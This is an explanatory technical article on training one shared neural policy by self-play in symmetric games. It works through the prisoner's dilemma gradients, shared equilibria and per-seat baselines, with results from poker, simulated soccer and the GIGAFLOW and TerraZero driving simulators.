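# Self-play with one shared policy in symmetric games: how strategy and cooperation change during training

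## Games, policies and training by self-play

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. With a shared policy, a single neural network plays every seat and is trained on the experience from all of them. Self-play has produced champion-level programs for backgammon, chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Results are more mixed in games where the players also gain by working together. For example, DipNet, a 2019 program for the board game Diplomacy, cooperated less effectively after self-play than before it. Explaining this difference requires terms from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

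### Games and seats

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several players act and each player's reward depends on what all of them do. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a fleet of autonomous vehicles as an example. In the simplest kind, the normal-form game, every player picks one action without seeing the others' choices, and a fixed rule determines each player's reward from the combination. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build more complex games from this one. A stochastic game adds a state that changes as the players act, like the position on a chessboard, and a partially observable game hides some of that state from some players, as poker does.

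A seat is one player's position in a game, such as White in chess or France in Diplomacy. One program can occupy several seats at once.

A game is symmetric when a player's payoff depends on the strategies played and not on which seat the player holds. In the formal definition given by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, all players have the same set of strategies, and if the players swap strategies, their payoffs swap too. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric. Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first, and neither is Diplomacy, because its seven powers start from different places on the map. Assigning seats at random makes such games symmetric, since every player has the same prospects before the draw. The network still has to play whichever seat it gets, so the input usually describes the position from the point of view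 of the player to move. In Murphy's chess example, the input lists the player's own pieces first and the opponent's second, and swapping the two lists lets the same network play the other side.

Games also differ in how far the players' interests coincide:

- In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 1 and the loser −1.
- In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward. An example is a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B, and both get 10 if they match and nothing if they don't.
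- In a mixed-motive game the interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, described below.

Game theorists often say "general-sum" for games with no restriction on the rewards, a class that includes all three.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most when the other players' strategies stay fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a solution, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. The coordination game has two good equilibria, both players choosing A or both choosing B, and the rules favour neither. It also has a poor equilibrium, in which both players toss a coin and earn 5 on average.

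Exploitability, a related measure for zero-sum games, is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a fixed policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who always plays paper, while a player who picks each move with equal probability loses nothing on average against any opponent.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a running example

The police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or betray the other, which counts as defecting. One player's payoffs, written as rewards where higher is better, are as follows.

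| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to the other player. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Albrecht and colleagues use −1, −5, 0 and −3 in the same four cells, which rank the outcomes in the same order.

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so it is the best response to anything the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

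Now let one network play both seats. With no history to observe, its whole policy is a single number p, the probability that it cooperates. Two copies cooperate together with probability p², defect together with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise one exploits the other. The average payoff per seat is

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which climbs from 1 at p = 0, through 2.25 at p = ½, to 3 at p = 1. So the copies do better together the more they cooperate, while either seat taken alone does better by defecting, and the fate of p depends on which of these two facts the training update follows.

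If the same two players meet many times, a policy can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known such policy, repeats the other player's last move, and so punishes a defector in the next round. The threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. A policy that consists only of p has no memory, so it can't react to earlier moves.

### Policies, returns and advantages

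A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the player observes. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, θ. The return is the sum of the rewards a player collects over a game, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count a little less. In chess, every reward before the last move is zero, so the return is the result of the game.

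Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights so as to raise the expected return, J(θ). The network plays some games with its current policy. The algorithm then makes the actions that turned out well somewhat more probable and the actions that turned out badly somewhat less. Leaving out the discount, the direction of the change is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) ]

Here oₜ is what the player observed at step t, aₜ is the action it took, and π(aₜ | oₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The size of Aₜ scales this move, and its sign determines whether the move makes the action more or less likely. E is an average over the games played. The algorithm takes a small step in the resulting direction, then plays again with the new weights.

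In REINFORCE, the oldest version of the method, the return from step t onwards takes the place of Aₜ. The resulting update is correct on average but very noisy. No payoff in the dilemma above is negative, so a sampled action never becomes less likely as a direct result of its own outcome. The policy learns only because good outcomes raise an action's probability more than poor ones do. Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends on the position but not on the action, reduces the noise. Murphy shows that this does not change the average update. The probabilities of all the actions sum to one, so the baseline's contributions cancel on average.

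The usual baseline is the value function, or critic, a network that predicts the future reward from a position, assuming that play continues under the current policy. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this prediction. At p = ½, an accurate critic for the dilemma predicts 2.25, so a defection that earned 5 has an advantage of 2.75, and a cooperative move that earned 0 against a defection has an advantage of −2.25.

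In long games, an advantage computed from the final result is noisy because hundreds of later moves also affect that result. Many algorithms therefore also use the critic to predict the outcome from one or a few steps ahead, instead of waiting for the game to end. This makes the estimate less noisy but introduces the critic's errors, and a badly trained critic can push the policy in the wrong direction.

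### Copies, shared weights and shared rewards

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two senses of "self-play" in the literature, algorithm self-play and policy self-play. In algorithm self-play, all players learn by the same algorithm, but each may have its own network. In policy self-play, a policy trains directly against itself. The purest form of policy self-play is a shared policy, where one network chooses every seat's actions based on what that seat observes and is updated on the pooled experience of all seats.

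A policy can play against earlier copies of itself as well as the current one. Many systems save these frozen copies, called checkpoints, during training and use them as opponents. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to choose the opponent. The simplest is to use only the latest version. Fictitious self-play draws from all past versions with equal probability, and a prioritised variant can favour those that are hard for the learner to beat.

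Playing against copies of oneself, sharing weights, and sharing rewards are separate features of self-play training, though people often confuse them. A learner facing a frozen checkpoint plays against a copy, but the checkpoint's weights don't change, and updates use only the learner's experience. When two players share the weights being trained, every update changes both players.

Weight sharing requires all players to have the same parameters, and *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this can hurt even a team with a single common reward. Suppose two robots earn a point only if they leave a room by different doors. With separate policies, one robot can always go left and the other right, so they succeed every time. If they share a policy and receive the same observation, each goes left with the same probability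 q, and they succeed with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. In the paper's own example, the loss grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The solution is to include each player's identity in what the network observes. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can represent a different policy for each player when the players' observations never overlap, which an identity label guarantees. Sharing weights therefore forces all players to behave alike only when the network cannot tell them apart.

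Agents can share a policy without sharing rewards. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines reward sharing as every agent receiving the same reward at every step. It treats sharing the policy and critic networks as a separate design choice, available without shared rewards when the agents are interchangeable. In the running example, both seats use the same p, but when only one defects, each receives its own payoff of 5 or 0. If each seat instead received the average of the two payoffs, they would still share p but would be playing a different game, in which one-sided defection gives both 2.5 and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other seat does.

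In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself, so researchers also test whether it can work with policies from separate training runs. This test is called cross-play.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) presents its results as a grid with one row and one column for each trained model. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, in which each model plays with the partner it trained with, and the cross-play score is the average of all the other cells. The paper uses the cross-play score as an easy substitute for testing whether a training method could produce partners for people.

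How well a policy works with an unfamiliar partner depends partly on how differently that partner was trained. The easiest test pairs policies from runs that differ only in their random seed. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) points out that success on this test does not show that a policy can work with policies trained by other algorithms, and tests both kinds of pairing. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) also pairs policies from different implementations of the same method, for instance ones that use different kinds of recurrent network.

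### Origins and appeal of the method

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, written at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon largely by playing itself. By 1993, after 1.5 million games, it was only slightly weaker than the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) combined self-play with tree search and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. Meanwhile, researchers working on cooperative tasks adopted the use of one network for several agents, which they call parameter sharing. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), a study of a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, interchangeable agents share both the policy and the critic. Murphy notes that several groups have more recently trained language models by self-play.

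One advantage of sharing a policy is that every seat produces training data for the same network. A seven-player game of Diplomacy provides seven records of play, where a learner in a single seat would get one. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) says this multiplies the training batch by the number of matching agents, and the 2017 parameter-sharing paper puts the gain in learning speed at nearly the number of agents. That is probably close to the upper limit, because players in the same game see the same events, so seven records from one game carry less information than seven from separate games.

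The other advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always at the learner's level. A beginner that plays only experts loses whatever it tries, so it learns little about which moves were better. Against a copy of itself, it wins about as often as it loses, and the opponent gets stronger as the learner improves, so nobody has to find or build stronger opponents.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's average score against itself over both seats stays at zero throughout training, however much its play changes or improves. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as matches against old checkpoints, to detect drift. Drift here means a lasting change in how the policy plays or cooperates during training, whether or not its score against itself changes.

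## How one shared update is computed, and what it improves

Each training step uses a batch of games to update the shared weights once. The update favours behaviour that would help one player if all the others kept playing as before. But the others use the same weights, so their behaviour changes too, and the update can leave every player worse off.

### One training step

1. The program puts the current policy, with weights θ, in every seat.
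2. The copies play a batch of games.
3. For each seat, the program stores the observations, actions and rewards as a separate record.
4. It computes an advantage for every action from the rewards of the seat that took it.
5. It works out a policy gradient for each record, as if a lone player had produced it, and averages the gradients over all seats and games.
6. It moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction, and the next batch starts with the new weights in every seat.

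With n seats, the direction is

g = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ Σₜ Aᵢₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ; θ) ]

This is the single-player formula with an extra index i for the seat. The advantage Aᵢₜ multiplies only the terms for seat i's actions, so one seat's reward never reinforces or discourages another seat's actions, even though the same network chose both.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to language models that play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a trading game. One model plays both seats, and the prompt tells it which player it is. At the end of a game, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The learner then updates all the model's weights on the text from both seats, including the reasoning. The training runs took 400 such steps, each using 128 samples of play.

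### The own-reward gradient and the team gradient

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, worked out what this average improves. Let V(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward of a randomly drawn seat that plays policy π₁ while all the other seats play π₂. Their Proposition 1 states that, with enough games to average out the noise,

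pooled update = ∇₁V(π, π)

where ∇₁ is the gradient in the first policy only, taken at the point where both policies are the current one. So the pooled update has the same direction, on average, as a simpler procedure: pick one seat at random, take a step that improves its own reward against fixed opponents, and copy the new weights to everybody. Using the records of all n seats makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change what it estimates.

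A seat's policy gradient contains only the probabilities of that seat's own actions. It treats the other players' moves as part of the environment, like dice rolls. Each seat's term is therefore the gradient of that seat's reward with respect to its own policy, and the average of these gradients is the gradient of the average reward.

The copies' actual average score is V(π, π), which depends on the weights through both arguments. By the chain rule its gradient has two parts:

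∇V(π, π) = ∇₁V + ∇₂V

The first part is the own-reward gradient, which the pooled update follows. The second part, which the pooled update leaves out, is the effect on a seat's reward when all the other copies change. Together, the two parts make up the team gradient, the direction in which the average score rises when all copies change at once.

### The two gradients in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. From the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the first player's expected reward is

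V(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The slope of a player's score in p is −(1 + q), which becomes −(1 + p) at q = p and is negative for every p. The slope in q, the effect of the other player cooperating more, is 4 − p, which is always positive and larger in size than the slope in p. At q = p, the two slopes add up to 3 − 2p, the slope of the average score 1 + 3p − p².

| p | Average score | Own-reward slope | Effect of the other copy | Team slope |
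| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | −1.2 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | −1.8 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

The sampled games give the same result. At p = 0.8, a cooperative move earns 2.4 on average and a defection earns 4.2. An accurate critic predicts 2.76, so the average advantage is −0.36 for cooperating and +1.44 for defecting. The update therefore makes defection more likely in both seats.

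Sharing weights does not by itself align the seats' interests. Suppose a step lowers p from 0.8 to 0.7. If only one seat changed, its expected payoff would rise from 2.76 to 2.94, the gain the gradient estimated, while the other seat's would fall to 2.44. Because both seats use the new weights, each now earns 2.61, less than before the step. The next batch does not correct this, because defecting still appears better than cooperating at p = 0.7.

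### Where the updates lead

If training converges, it should do so at a policy that no seat could improve on alone. Vadori and colleagues call this a shared equilibrium. They define it using a higher-level game in which two players each submit a complete policy and the payoff is V. A policy is a shared equilibrium if submitting it is a best response to an opponent who submits the same one. They compare this with two people who each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who gets White, so a program that is good only with White is a poor choice. In the dilemma, the only shared equilibrium is p = 0.

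Self-play does not reach a shared equilibrium in every game. The proof requires a condition that the paper names extended transitivity. There must be some bounded measure T of a policy, which the paper likens to skill, that goes up whenever a policy finds a worthwhile improvement against itself. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

if V(y, x) − V(x, x) > ε, then T(y) − T(x) > δ

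Every step that gains more than ε against the previous policy adds more than δ to T. T is bounded, so only finitely many such steps are possible. When no such step remains, no seat can gain more than ε by changing alone, and the policy is a shared equilibrium to within ε. If the game also has finitely many observations and actions and bounded rewards, an exact shared equilibrium exists.

A zero-sum game meets the condition with T = t if each policy has a fixed strength t and the payoff is the difference in strength. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet it because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so T would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value. Training can cycle through the three moves in the same order.

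The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition. Switching the probability of cooperating from x to y gains (x − y)(1 + x) against a copy that still plays x. A gain above ε therefore means that this probability has fallen by more than ε/2, so T can be the probability of defecting. The theorem guarantees that self-play arrives at defection, to within ε. The "skill" that grows during self-play is readiness to defect, while the average score falls towards 1. A convergence guarantee of this kind therefore does not show whether the copies end up better off.

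It also assumes that every step gains at least ε and that the steps continue as long as any policy offers such a gain. A real training run doesn't guarantee either, because a neural network takes small, noisy steps and may stall where no slight change of the weights helps, even though a very different policy would. Vadori, Ardon and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations*, later derived convergence rates for the shared-policy method, which they used to train simulated currency dealers, but these rates also depend on a transitivity assumption. The researchers note that no known algorithm is certain to find a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games with many players and continuous actions, such as the one their dealers play.

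### Sharing the rewards as well

The missing half of the team gradient comes back if the seats share their rewards. In the dilemma, let each seat receive the sum of the two payoffs:

V(p, q) + V(q, p) = 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq

The slope in p alone, at q = p, is now 3 − 2p. This equals the team slope, which is +1.4 at p = 0.8, so the ordinary pooled update moves the policy towards full cooperation. If each seat receives the average instead of the sum, the slope is half as large and has the same sign.

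*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves in Proposition D.2 that, in any two-player symmetric game, the gradient of one seat's expected reward, taken through both copies of the policy, is proportional to the gradient of the summed rewards. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of one policy have equal expected rewards, so any change to both copies that raises one seat's reward also raises the total. A program can compute this gradient in two ways. It can add up the rewards and leave the update as it was, or it can keep each seat's own reward and multiply it by the gradients of both seats' actions.

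Aghajohari and colleagues add the team gradient to a method that trains an agent against a network approximating a best response to it. Without the team gradient, agents trained on a six-round dilemma learned to defect in the first round and then mirror the opponent's moves, so two such agents never start cooperating with each other. With it, the agents learned tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid can pick up their own coins or take each other's, agents trained with the combined method scored 0.33 against themselves, compared with 0.34 for two players who never take each other's coins.

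The paper calls the added term "self-play", but Vadori and colleagues use the same word for the own-reward update in their 2020 proof. In the dilemma, these two forms of self-play push p in opposite directions, so a claim that self-play helps or harms cooperation means little unless we know which gradient the program computed.

A chess program that followed the team gradient would learn nothing, because the rewards of the two copies always cancel in a symmetric zero-sum game. Aghajohari and colleagues show as a corollary that the team gradient is zero in such games. All the progress of self-play there comes from the own-reward gradient, which is also the gradient that lowers p in the dilemma.

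### When all seats have the same reward

Adding up the payoffs turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game. In symmetric games of this class, each of the n interchangeable copies contributes equally to the common score, so the team gradient points in the same direction as the own-reward gradient and is n times as large. The pooled update therefore follows the gradient of the score that the copies actually get.

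Suppose training ends at a shared policy that no small change, made by all copies at once, would improve. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that no single copy can then raise the common reward by deviating alone, however large its deviation.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one copy could help the team by switching to some action, and let every copy shift a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one copy switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is on the order of ε². For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from several copies switching together. This small change made by all copies would therefore improve the score, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

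Once a shared policy has reached such an optimum, training one copy further while the others stay frozen cannot help; any improvement requires changing at least two copies. The result holds approximately when the rewards are nearly equal or the policy is near an optimum. It doesn't hold in the dilemma with separate rewards, where p = 1 is the best shared policy but either copy gains 2 by defecting.

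The best shared policy can be an unstable equilibrium, where small differences between the agents' policies raise the reward. In the paper's example, two taxis serve one group of people who want to go home and another who want to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If both choose home with probability p, the expected reward is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p = ½. This is an equilibrium because when one taxi chooses each destination with equal probability, the expected reward is 1.5 whatever the other does. But if one taxi chooses home with probability 0.6 and the other chooses work with probability 0.6, the expected reward rises to 1.52. It keeps rising as these probabilities increase, and reaches 2 when the taxis always split up. Two copies of the same policy can't make these changes if they have no way to tell themselves apart.

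Emmons and colleagues prove that the taxi example is typical. Except in certain degenerate games, an optimum among shared policies is unstable if it is randomised, because some combination of small changes that differ between players improves the score. To see how often this happens, they generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination, and ran 20 searches for the best shared policy in each game. In games with random payoffs, the best policy found was randomised, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never randomised in games that reward everyone for choosing the same action.

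The runs also show that a local optimum can fall short of the best one. A single run found the best known solution up to 93% of the time in small random games, but as little as 24% of the time in harder settings. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time, so restarting from different initial policies is worthwhile, at least in games this small. The proof and the experiments both use payoff tables and explicit probabilities. A deep network trained on a long game may never get close enough to an optimum for the theorem to be very informative about it.

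A result from complexity theory suggests that no method is much better than this kind of climbing. Without the symmetry requirement, an equilibrium of a common-payoff game is easy to find by picking the best entry in the payoff table. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows that finding an equilibrium in which interchangeable players act alike is complete for CLS, a class of problems that gradient-style local search can solve, though not always quickly. Barring a major breakthrough, no other algorithm for the general problem can beat gradient descent by more than a polynomial factor.

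### Seats that are not quite equal

When the seats differ, as in chess or Diplomacy, training usually needs two adjustments, one to the policy and one to the baseline.

The policy needs an identity label in its input, as the two robots at the doors did. In their 2020 market experiments, Vadori and colleagues use each merchant's type as the label, which includes how much stock the merchant is willing to hold. Proposition 1 still applies, with V averaged over the seats, so if the network represents the seats badly or has too little capacity, an update can raise the average by helping one seat while hurting another.

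Each seat needs its own baseline because the two seats have different expected returns. In the games of Liu and colleagues, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games before training and 62.4% after 400 steps. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average return by then was about +0.25 for the first seat and −0.25 for the second. A single baseline for both seats would be zero, because the rewards are zero-sum, so subtracting it would change nothing. A win from the better seat would then count as much as a less likely win from the worse one.

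Their solution, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a separate running average b of the returns R for each seat in each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

With α = 0.95, the average tracks the last few dozen results, so it adjusts as the balance between the seats shifts. At the end of training, the advantage is about 0.75 for a win from the first seat and about 1.25 for a win from the second.

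Using a single baseline for both seats can severely damage training because it leaves the gradient noisy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Impasse* that it biases the gradient, but a baseline that is simply subtracted does not, since any number that doesn't depend on the action cancels out on average. Liu and colleagues trained a model with no baseline, which in a zero-sum game is practically the same as one baseline for both seats. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 steps, and it began to answer with a bare move. Its accuracy on mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, fell from 35% to 12%. The size of the gradient fluctuated and then dropped to nearly zero. With a separate baseline for each seat, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score on general reasoning tests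 rose from 40% to 47%.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, tested the separate baselines more narrowly, by removing them and leaving the rest of the training as it was. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model per game and tested each on several games. Some of the results, as normalised returns with the first seat before the slash:

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate baselines | One baseline |
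| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-card poker | Three-card poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Three-card poker | Leduc poker (unseen) | 63.9 / 62.1 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
| Noughts and crosses | Noughts and crosses | 75.3 / 32.1 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Noughts and crosses | Leduc poker (unseen) | 58.4 / 27.7 | 51.0 / 49.9 |
| Hanabi, small version | Hanabi, small version | 55.6 | 52.5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that separate baselines matter only where the seats' returns differ. This fits the small drop in performance without them in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players score the same, and the large drop for the poker model on unseen poker. Noughts and crosses fits less well, because the seats have very different prospects there, yet the model did better from the first seat without separate baselines.

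Some methods also divide each advantage by the spread of the returns. On a search task, *Dr. MAS* (2026) compared a mean and spread shared by all agents with separate ones for each agent. Separating either one helped, and separating the spread helped more. However, the agents in that study were separate models. When seats share weights, dividing by each seat's own spread gives more weight to seats whose returns vary little, so the update no longer improves the plain average over seats.

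If every game ends the same way, the running-average baseline converges to that result, every advantage goes to zero, and the policy stops changing, even if it plays badly. Wang and colleagues observed this in a negotiation game. Training reward and game length rose while the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell, and soon nearly all its self-play games had the same outcome.

When their method detects the standstill, it raises the baseline for games with the usual outcome and lowers it for games with a rare one. Because this baseline depends on how the game ended, it no longer cancels out, and the update deliberately departs from the own-reward gradient to favour unusual outcomes. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.4 in the negotiation game against three commercial models, compared with 16.8 for Liu and colleagues' method.

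## Strategies that appear as the copies improve together

Through many small policy updates, self-play has produced tactics that nobody programmed, such as bluffing at poker, merging in heavy traffic and passing a ball. These tactics appear because every change to the shared policy also changes the opponents. A reply that worked against earlier copies may fail against the new ones, and it then has a negative advantage in the next batch of games. Researchers call the resulting series of increasingly difficult opponents an automatic curriculum.

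### How one tactic leads to the next

Three-card poker shows how new strategies appear. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means not betting. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins the pot. Suppose the copies begin cautiously, betting and calling only with a king.

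1. Checking with a jack always loses 1 chip. Betting with it wins 1 chip if the second player folds a queen and loses 2 if the second player has the king, an average of −0.5. Bluffing is half a chip better than checking, so the update makes it more frequent.
2. Folding a queen costs 1 chip. Calling with it wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so calling becomes the better reply once more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs. The update now makes calling more frequent.
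3. Once the second player calls with more than a third of its queens, a bluff loses more on average than a check, and the update starts to discourage bluffing.

This sequence can stall because the policy gradient reinforces only actions that the policy samples. If the probability of betting with a jack has fallen almost to zero, the copies never learn to bluff. Many programs therefore add a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The sequence can also stall if small changes to the network cannot produce the counter-tactic. For example, if a plan earns a reward only when four moves are all correct, getting three of them right produces no training signal. Finally, it can stall if the old reply and the new one earn the same reward. If stopping at a stop sign never changes a car's reward, training cannot teach the car to stop there.

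### From chasing the ball to passing it

In an early example of such a progression, Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated players for two-a-side soccer (*Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, 2019). They trained a population of 32 agents, each with its own network rather than a single shared policy, and drew four at random for each match. Two agents could therefore be teammates in one match and opponents in the next.

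Beginners score too rarely to learn from goals alone, so the players also earned small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. At first both teammates crowded around the ball, as the first of these rewards encourages. Meanwhile, a second process adjusted how much each reward counted. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward settings, with small random changes. This process selected for winning matches, and the reward for running to the ball soon lost importance. Teammates spread out, and passes over more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance.

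The researchers also set up a test in which one player has the ball, two opponents stand ahead and a teammate waits on the left or the right. In 100 trials after 5 billion training steps, the agent made no passes when the teammate was on one side and 31 when the teammate was on the other. After 80 billion steps, the same agent made 76 and 56 passes, and interceptions fell from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27.

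The reward had no term for passing. The agents learned to pass because it helped them win matches, and teammates win or lose together. The study is good evidence that competition can produce teamwork, but not that a single shared policy would have learned it, since the agents played with and against 31 differently trained agents.

### One driver in every car

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a single policy network to control every road user in their simulator, GIGAFLOW. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a map. Each road user has a random destination and a random size, from a pedestrian's footprint to a large vehicle's. The network observes the positions and speeds of nearby road users but not their destinations.

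Each agent collects its own reward, which is a sum of several terms. The program draws most of the coefficients afresh for every agent in every episode:

| Event | Reward | Range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | Must come within 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision | −(a + 0.1 × speed) | a from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −b | b from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −c | c from 0 to 1 |
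| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −d per limit exceeded | d from 0 to 0.1 |
| Keeping to the lane | Small amounts at each step | Preferred position up to half a metre either side of the centre |

Smaller terms reward forward motion and discourage reversing and wasting time. The network's input includes its own agent's coefficients, so it can drive aggressively when *a* is near 0 and cautiously when *a* is near 3. It never observes other agents' coefficients and has to handle whatever driving style they have. To add drivers who make mistakes, the program occasionally hides other vehicles from up to 5% of the agents and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. It leaves these agents' records out of training.

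A full run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Most of the driving was uneventful, so the critic predicted it well and the advantages were close to zero. The program discards samples whose advantage is less than 1% of a running average of the largest, about 80% of the total, so the updates come mostly from moments that went better or worse than the critic predicted. In shorter test runs, training without this filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the outside benchmarks.

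The checkpoints show the curriculum at work. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one:

| Training steps | What the cars did |
| --- | --- |
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Began to merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the left lane |
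| 100 billion | All got through reliably |

The cars needed a trillion steps to master a harder test, in which road closures force three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights. They also learned to take turns at merges, work through crowded roundabouts, clear occasional gridlocks and turn around in several moves when an accident blocked the way. The training used no human driving data, and no reward term describes any of these manoeuvres. The reward does directly cover lane-keeping, red lights and smooth driving.

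Driving is a mixed-motive game, and the pooled update follows each car's own reward. Traffic probably still becomes orderly because a collision lowers both cars' rewards. Letting another car in is often the best response for a driver who would otherwise crash, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma cooperating is never the best response.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, in three outside simulators. CARLA has synthetic towns with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate scenes from recordings of real traffic. The scores are out of 100, and the researchers devised the Waymax score themselves.

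| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier result in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, official testing routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

Rule-based programs drove the other cars in these tests, although in nuPlan and Waymax those cars started from recorded positions. The scores are far better evidence of skill than results from self-play because the policy wasn't driving among copies of itself, but it wasn't driving among people either.

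In self-play, fifty copies of the policy shared the road, all with coefficients set for safe driving. A car covered about 3 million km on average, equal to 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. The comparison favors the policy, since the copies met only other careful copies. The result is a measure of how reliably the copies drive with each other, and only weak evidence of how they would drive among people.

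### Adding road users that do not learn

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) extended this recipe in *TerraZero* at Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. A single policy again controls all the learning agents, with randomised rewards and no human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues warn that a policy training only against copies of itself can settle into degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria. They therefore add scripted road users and obstacles, including rule-following cars, crashed vehicles, construction sites and jaywalking pedestrians. Their behaviour follows set rules that do not change with the shared policy, so the policy cannot come to depend on everyone else adapting to it.

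On nuPlan's val14 test, the policy scored 94.19, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8, but Wu and colleagues set the reward and vehicle coefficients separately for each benchmark. The gain was much larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 rare and awkward scenes, where the policy scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InterPlan's construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers resemble the scripted scenes in training. The people who designed those scenes therefore contributed to the gain.

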